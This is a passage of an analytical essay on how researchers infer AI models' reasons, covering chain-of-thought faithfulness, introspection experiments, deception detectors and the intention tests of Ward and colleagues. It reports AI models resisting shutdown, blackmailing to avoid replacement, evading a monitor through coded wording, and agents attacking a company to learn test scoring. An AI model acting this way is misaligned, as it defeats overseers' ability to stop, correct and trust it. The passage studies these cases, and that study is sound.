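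*Position* (2026) describes a test that could catch this. The test changes the factors described as decisive in the chain and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. If the Chancellor would still introduce the tax after learning that it wouldn't reduce obesity, her memo didn't state her actual reason.

### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that we shouldn't treat a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it. They propose four conditions that it has to meet:

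- **Relevance:** the steps should matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would make a difference to the answer.
- **Dependence:** the answer should depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else that the reasoning was made to fit.
- **Completeness:** the chain should include every factor that was critical to the answer.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning should meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic.

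Soundness seems out of place in this list. If a model gets a wrong answer because it multiplied two numbers incorrectly, a faithful account has to include the mistake. Barez and colleagues partly concede this when they say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The other conditions are more convincing. Completeness doesn't require the chain to describe everything that happens in the network, just as a woman can explain why she opened the window without mentioning her spinal cord.

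*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* goes further and holds that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning. On this view, the model generates the text after, alongside, or only partly through the computations that yield the answer. Mosh Levy and colleagues (2025) suggest almost the reverse, that a chain is best seen as an "externalized computational state", like rough working on paper. Rough working can be part of how a person reaches an answer, even though it isn't meant to tell anyone anything.

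Jia and Mu's results suggest that each description fits some cases. When a model needs its written steps to solve a hard problem, those steps help produce the answer, and a reader may be able to see where the model went wrong. But they may not show why the model took those steps and not others. If it agreed with a user because of her suggestion and the steps don't mention the suggestion, they don't explain why it agreed.

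An explanation that a model gives after answering may also misdescribe how it reached the answer. In another of Lindsey's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table to estimate the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model had learned how people explain addition, and this account of its own method was at best incomplete.

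Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether a model's later explanation of an answer draws at all on the process that produced it. Eftekharizadeh told models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often. But when Eftekharizadeh asked four models to explain their answers, three of them credited the expert in at most 1.8% of their explanations.

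The expert's opinion could have shaped the explanation even though the explanation omitted it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models for a representation of which option the expert had chosen. In one model, altering what seemed to be this representation changed the explanation's likely wording. But altering a direction that the same procedure had found from scrambled labels, which carried no information about the expert's choice, had 61–76% as large an effect. A fourth model passed one version of the test, though the alterations in that version differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link between explanation and decision is "not established", which does not rule it out.

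### Reports about inner states

Giving a reason for an answer means identifying what made the difference to it, which goes beyond describing an inner state. A person can be right that she is angry with her sister but wrong that her anger kept her from the wedding. So evidence that models can report their inner states wouldn't show that they know why they act, though they would probably need some such ability to know this through introspection.

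In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by putting concepts into models' activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations when a model read "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

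Lindsey requires a model's report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. This dependence must also be internal, because a model that keeps mentioning dust could infer from its own words that it is thinking about dust. He therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model first said that it noticed an injected thought and then named the concept. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it has the thought, not just say the word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

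Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to notice one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so its successes weren't explained by greater agreeableness. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When the model did succeed, it often described how the thought felt, but nothing in the experiment confirms those details.

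*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found similar abilities in models that anyone can download. It also found that noticing an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms, so a model might correctly report an injection but name the wrong concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model's most likely answer was "no" with or without an injection. But its middle layers still showed signs of detecting one, and changes in the likelihood of its answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about the concept, roughly enough to tell three equally likely concepts apart. A model's denial can therefore be a poor guide to what its activations contain.

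One of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on reasons. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply as if the model had produced it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model said the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

This is a bit like the choice blindness experiments, except that Lindsey could alter the model's earlier state as well as what it seemed to have done. The result suggests that the model's account of what it intended depends on its earlier activations and not only on how well the word fits. It also shows that an account can depend on an inner state and still be false, because the model hadn't written the word in either case.

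*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, suggests why models can report some states and not others. Researchers there measured how a small change in a model's activations would affect the words it later wrote, averaged over a thousand prompts. They used these averages to translate the activations at any moment into a short list of words that the model was ready to use. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", although the model wrote neither word.

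When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Most of its processing lay outside them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this processing to the way our brains adjust our posture without our noticing. If the comparison is right, we should expect a model to report an intermediate result more reliably than a shortcut like the one it used to add 36 and 59. Ericsson and Simon made a similar claim about people who do sums in their heads.

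The study also found that training a model to say different things can change how it acts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations of those principles largely undid the improvement. This suggests that a model's reports and its actions can draw on the same internal states. But a model might still be ready to say "honest" when explaining something it did for another reason.

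Translating activations into words doesn't by itself explain what they do. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about a related method, which turns activations into English sentences. Researchers train it by checking whether a second network can rebuild the activations from the sentence. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can pass this check by identifying the state without describing what the state does, just as "the red thing" can identify the brick that broke a window without explaining why the window broke.

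Models' reports about their states also respond to suggestion. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four commercial models an impossible task, where the system rejected everything they submitted. The models had to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with each action. They also had a tool described as clearing their internal buffers and restoring them to a neutral state, but it did not make the task possible. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average. A tool that only checked the system's status had less effect.

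The tool's description affected the ratings more than the message it returned did, and in two of the four models the effect remained even when they were told to ignore such language and rate only their progress. So the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. Szeider points out that they might still have been accurate reports of an inner state, because the experiment kept the task fixed but not the models' activations. A patient who takes a sugar pill may truthfully report less pain although her injury hasn't changed. To find out whether the models' ratings were accurate in this way, researchers would need to know which activations correspond to distress, if any do, and whether the tool's description changed them.

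## How to establish what an AI system was trying to do

Since a language model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, researchers also try to infer its aims from what it does. We do the same with animals. If a dog runs to the kitchen when it hears the fridge open, we conclude that it expects food there, because we know that it likes food. If we didn't know what it liked, we could just as well conclude that it expects company.

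Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that we can often guess an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually take an animal's desires for granted, since most animals want to eat, mate and stay out of danger. But we are unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes, so a single action fits many combinations of the two. The man with the umbrella posed a similar problem, but we could look at his washing and his bets, and assume that he expected the same weather all morning.

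### Deceiving on purpose and by reflex

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind encountered this problem while studying deception. Developers want a detector for strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test whether a detector works, they need examples they know to be deceptive and others they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the necessary examples.

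A stick insect fools birds by its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and whine when it only wants to play. Its owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may have no idea what she believes. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. To find out whether the dog is more like the poker player, we could see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it goes on whining exactly as before, it is probably acting from habit.

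It is often hard to tell whether a model is acting from habit or strategy. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and a second copy used the summaries to decide who should get a loan. The researchers rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but used a monitor to penalise summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. The model may have planned to evade the monitor, or it may have learned a habit of criticising those applicants without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say only further experiments could settle the question.

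A model's beliefs can also change with the conversation. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said it was Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the first instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a researcher who assumed it still believed it was Gemini would record an honest mistake as a lie.

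With people, the best evidence of a lie is often an action that conflicts with it. If a man says the ice is safe and then walks round the lake, we conclude that he doesn't think it is safe. A model that only holds conversations takes no actions that we could check its statements against, so we can only compare them with each other. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that do things, such as writing and running software, although they warn that the behaviour of these models also has more possible explanations.

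### A test for intention

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that researchers can test without first knowing a system's goals. Roughly, an agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if it would have no reason to act if that outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew that he would.

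More exactly, we compare what the agent did with an alternative, and suppose that the alternative would also have brought about the outcome. The agent intended the outcome if this makes the alternative at least as good. Take Amelie's trip to Chicago. Suppose that seeing Carol is worth 6 to her and seeing Steve is worth 3, and that she can buy either an expensive ticket or a cheap one:

| | Ticket costs 4 | Ticket costs 2 |
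|---|---|---|
| She goes and sees both | 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 | 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 |
| She stays at home and sees neither | 0 | 0 |
| She stays at home and Carol visits her | 6 | 6 |
| She stays at home and Steve visits her | 3 | 3 |
| She stays at home and both visit her | 9 | 9 |

When the ticket costs 4, Amelie would stay at home if Carol visited her, so she intends to see Carol. She would still go if only Steve visited, so seeing him is just a welcome side effect. When the ticket costs 2, she would stay at home only if both visited. Ward and colleagues let several outcomes count as intended together, provided that no smaller group of them would be enough to change the decision, so in this case Amelie intends to see them both.

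This result is sensible because Steve alone is worth a fare of 2 but not a fare of 4. But it doesn't meet Davidson's challenge, because Amelie might care enough about Steve to justify the fare and still go only because of Carol. The definition can't represent this case because it assumes that everything an agent values counts towards its decision.

Ward and colleagues' definition of intention also doesn't cover Davidson's climber, whose hand slackens because he is horrified at wanting to let go. The definition applies only where there is a decision, and the climber never decides to let go. Ward and colleagues do discuss a similar case, in which a man called Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say that he didn't intend to kill his uncle in this way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian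 was. That explanation doesn't apply to the climber, who knows exactly who is on the rope.

To apply the definition to a program, researchers guarantee an outcome in advance and see whether the program behaves differently. Other researchers had trained a program to play a video game in which the coin it was meant to collect was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin right in front of the program, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passes the test for intending to get the coin.

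Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help instead. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. They take the change in its answer as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make him seek help.

Another of their examples shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive. When the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. By the definition, it had translated the text *in order to* teach him to make explosives. But perhaps it hadn't recognised what the text was about until he named the explosive, or the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence changed what GPT-4 believed or wanted, as well as ensuring that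 the user would know how to make the explosive whether or not it translated the text. We would make the same mistake if we phoned Amelie to say that Carol was coming to visit, and also mentioned a plane crash.

Non-causalists could accept Ward and colleagues' definition because it doesn't require an inner state that caused the decision. In the causal models it uses, the causes are decisions and the effects are outcomes. D'Oro already asks whether her daughter would have come to the supermarket without the promise of a magazine, and Fritts says that her shopper would put the eggs back if nobody wanted omelettes. A causalist will ask what makes it true that the agent would have acted differently, as Sarah Paul asked Fritts. For a program, researchers can look for the answer in its activations.

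An interpretivist would treat the numbers in Amelie's table as part of an interpretation, would expect other numbers to fit her choices equally well, and would want to see many choices before attributing any intention. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural test identifies what an agent really intends, but they assume that the agent always does what best serves its goals, however circumstances change, and that it changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Together these assumptions are much stronger than the rough rationality that Davidson's interpreter relies on, and Ward and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far language models satisfy them.

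### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems acting on their own, reported that some models avoided being shut down. Each model had a series of maths problems to solve. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. OpenAI's o3 often prevented the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even when its instructions told it to comply.

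o3 may have wanted to survive, or it may only have wanted to finish the problems and treated the shutdown as an obstacle. It may also have been unable to tell which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. Palisade Research didn't claim to have found a wish to survive. Its *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that resisted "in order to continue pursuing their goals", and suggests that current training makes models pursue tasks too relentlessly.

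Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | How often it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might appear, and it should comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
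| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing until it had finished the problems, then to shut down | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including Gemini's attempts to hand in its answers early or save its work, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The 7% therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

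Gemini's chains of thought fit the explanation that its instructions were unclear. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the notice might be part of the puzzle. A comment on the post compares Gemini's position to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the next key will end the game. Many players would assume they were supposed to find a way round this. Chains of thought aren't always faithful, but here the effect of rewording the instructions supports them.

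The test that Ward and colleagues propose helps distinguish the possible motives. If Gemini stayed on only to finish the problems, it should stop resisting once they are finished, and it did stop. In the runs where it tried to stay on, it would still have *intended* to do so by their definition, because they count the necessary steps of a plan as intended. One of their examples is a robot that resists being switched off until it has fetched the coffee. But these runs give no sign that Gemini wanted to stay on as an end in itself.

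The results don't rule out a wish to survive. An instruction that takes priority over everything else might override a weak one, just as a loyal employee may work through lunch although she is hungry. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept this, and claim only that the wording has too large an effect for this test to detect such a wish. Their final instruction also told Gemini how to comply, because it had sometimes stopped responding, believing that shutting down required this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply rather than from stating which instruction took priority.

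Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task only lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

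Thorstad thinks these results give little reason to expect future systems to resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. The tests used a single harmless task, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. That conclusion about catastrophes is fair, but unclear wording alone does not easily explain why GPT-5 always complied with an instruction that Grok 4 usually disregarded. The two models must differ in how they weigh a task against an order to stop, or in how they read such orders. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported that a model controlling a robot also resisted shutdown. Explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but, in simulated trials, did not eliminate it.

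Some evidence doesn't fit the explanation that models only want to finish their tasks. A comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post cites a test by Anthropic in which models learned from fictional emails that a company was about to replace them. Most of them still resorted to blackmail when they had been given no goal and the replacement had the same aims. Anthropic couldn't tell how much a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the setup each contributed to this.

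Another commenter objects that the distinction between surviving and finishing a task matters less than it seems. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, so a model that pursues goals hard enough will resist it without any special attachment to its own existence. Someone replies in the same discussion that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If the goal comes from the user's instructions, the user can add that stopping always takes priority, whereas a goal that the model brings to every conversation might persist despite such an instruction. The reply seems right on this point, at least as long as models continue to follow such instructions.

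### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think that researchers have been too quick to see motives in models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

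A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". She may have been inventing a name for the swan, or just naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would learn language, and he recorded every session so that he could count what Nim did. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suggested that the animals had learned only that making lots of signs brought food or tickling sooner.

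Summerfield and colleagues blame four things for the mistaken belief that apes had learned language: excitement about an astonishing claim, researchers' strong desire for it to be true, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and the lack of a clear idea of what would count as language or what else could explain the signs. They see similar faults in research on scheming. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, said that nothing else mattered, and then let it discover that its developers had a different goal. It sometimes acted against the developers, and the researchers called this scheming. But the model may have been following the researchers' instructions, much as the chimpanzee Nim made the signs that his trainers prompted. Summerfield and colleagues argue only that the evidence doesn't support strong conclusions about whether models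 can scheme.

The comparison is a good criticism of conclusions that rest on a few striking transcripts. It is less damaging to the research as a whole, because researchers can put a model through the same situation many times and change one detail. Terrace couldn't repeat an afternoon with Nim and leave out one of the trainer's gestures, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda did nearly the equivalent with Gemini. They also tested a more mundane explanation of its behaviour, as Terrace had done for the apes. Palisade Research accepts part of the criticism. It says that most research on models' behaviour so far produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something but not when or why. It plans to vary the circumstances systematically and examine what happens inside models.

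Evidence from inside a model might settle questions that rewording its prompt can't. Suppose researchers found where a model represents that it is about to be wiped, and suppressed that representation without affecting anything else. If the model still resisted shutdown as often as before, a wish to avoid being wiped wouldn't explain its resistance. But the researchers would have to know that they had found the right representation. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that a deception detector that works on models with a trained habit of giving wrong answers may fail on a model that deceives strategically.

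Outside the laboratory, researchers may have only records to work from. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR studied the messages and reasoning transcripts of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how a test was scored, not to steal its answers.

### Repairs and legal responsibility

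Developers who mistake a model's motive are likely to choose the wrong fix. If Gemini resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted, clearer instructions will help. If it resisted because training had rewarded finishing tasks above all else, clearer instructions will help only in the situations they mention, and the training has to change. A commenter defending Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post calls clearer instructions a "sticking plaster".

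Developers can sometimes fix a model's behaviour without knowing its motive. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, where developers can measure how often a model flatters its users and train it to do so less. This works less well for a model that deceives strategically, because it might behave well whenever it recognises that someone is measuring its behaviour and deceive people the rest of the time.

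Courts face a similar choice about whether to look for a motive. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out that liability in criminal law, copyright and the law of free speech often depends on what someone intended. They hold that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way that people do, so if the law required an intention, people might escape liability by leaving the harmful act to a program. They recommend objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of what the agent had in mind. In a shorter version of the argument, they add that the people who design, deploy and use the programs are the responsible parties, not the programs.

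Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep the question of intention, and propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person. Their approach keeps the distinction between a system that misleads a customer by accident and one that misleads her to make a sale, which an objective standard may lose. But a court would then need the kind of evidence that researchers are still arguing about, and would have to decide which sense of "intend" it meant. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Bob didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, but they deliberately leave out what lawyers call indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain.

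If a company's model ignored a shutdown notice, an objective standard would give a court easier questions to answer, such as whether the company had tested the model with conflicting instructions and had another way to stop the model. The court would not need to know whether the model wanted to survive, wanted to finish its work or thought the notice was part of a puzzle. The company's engineers would still need to know, because they have to decide whether to rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.
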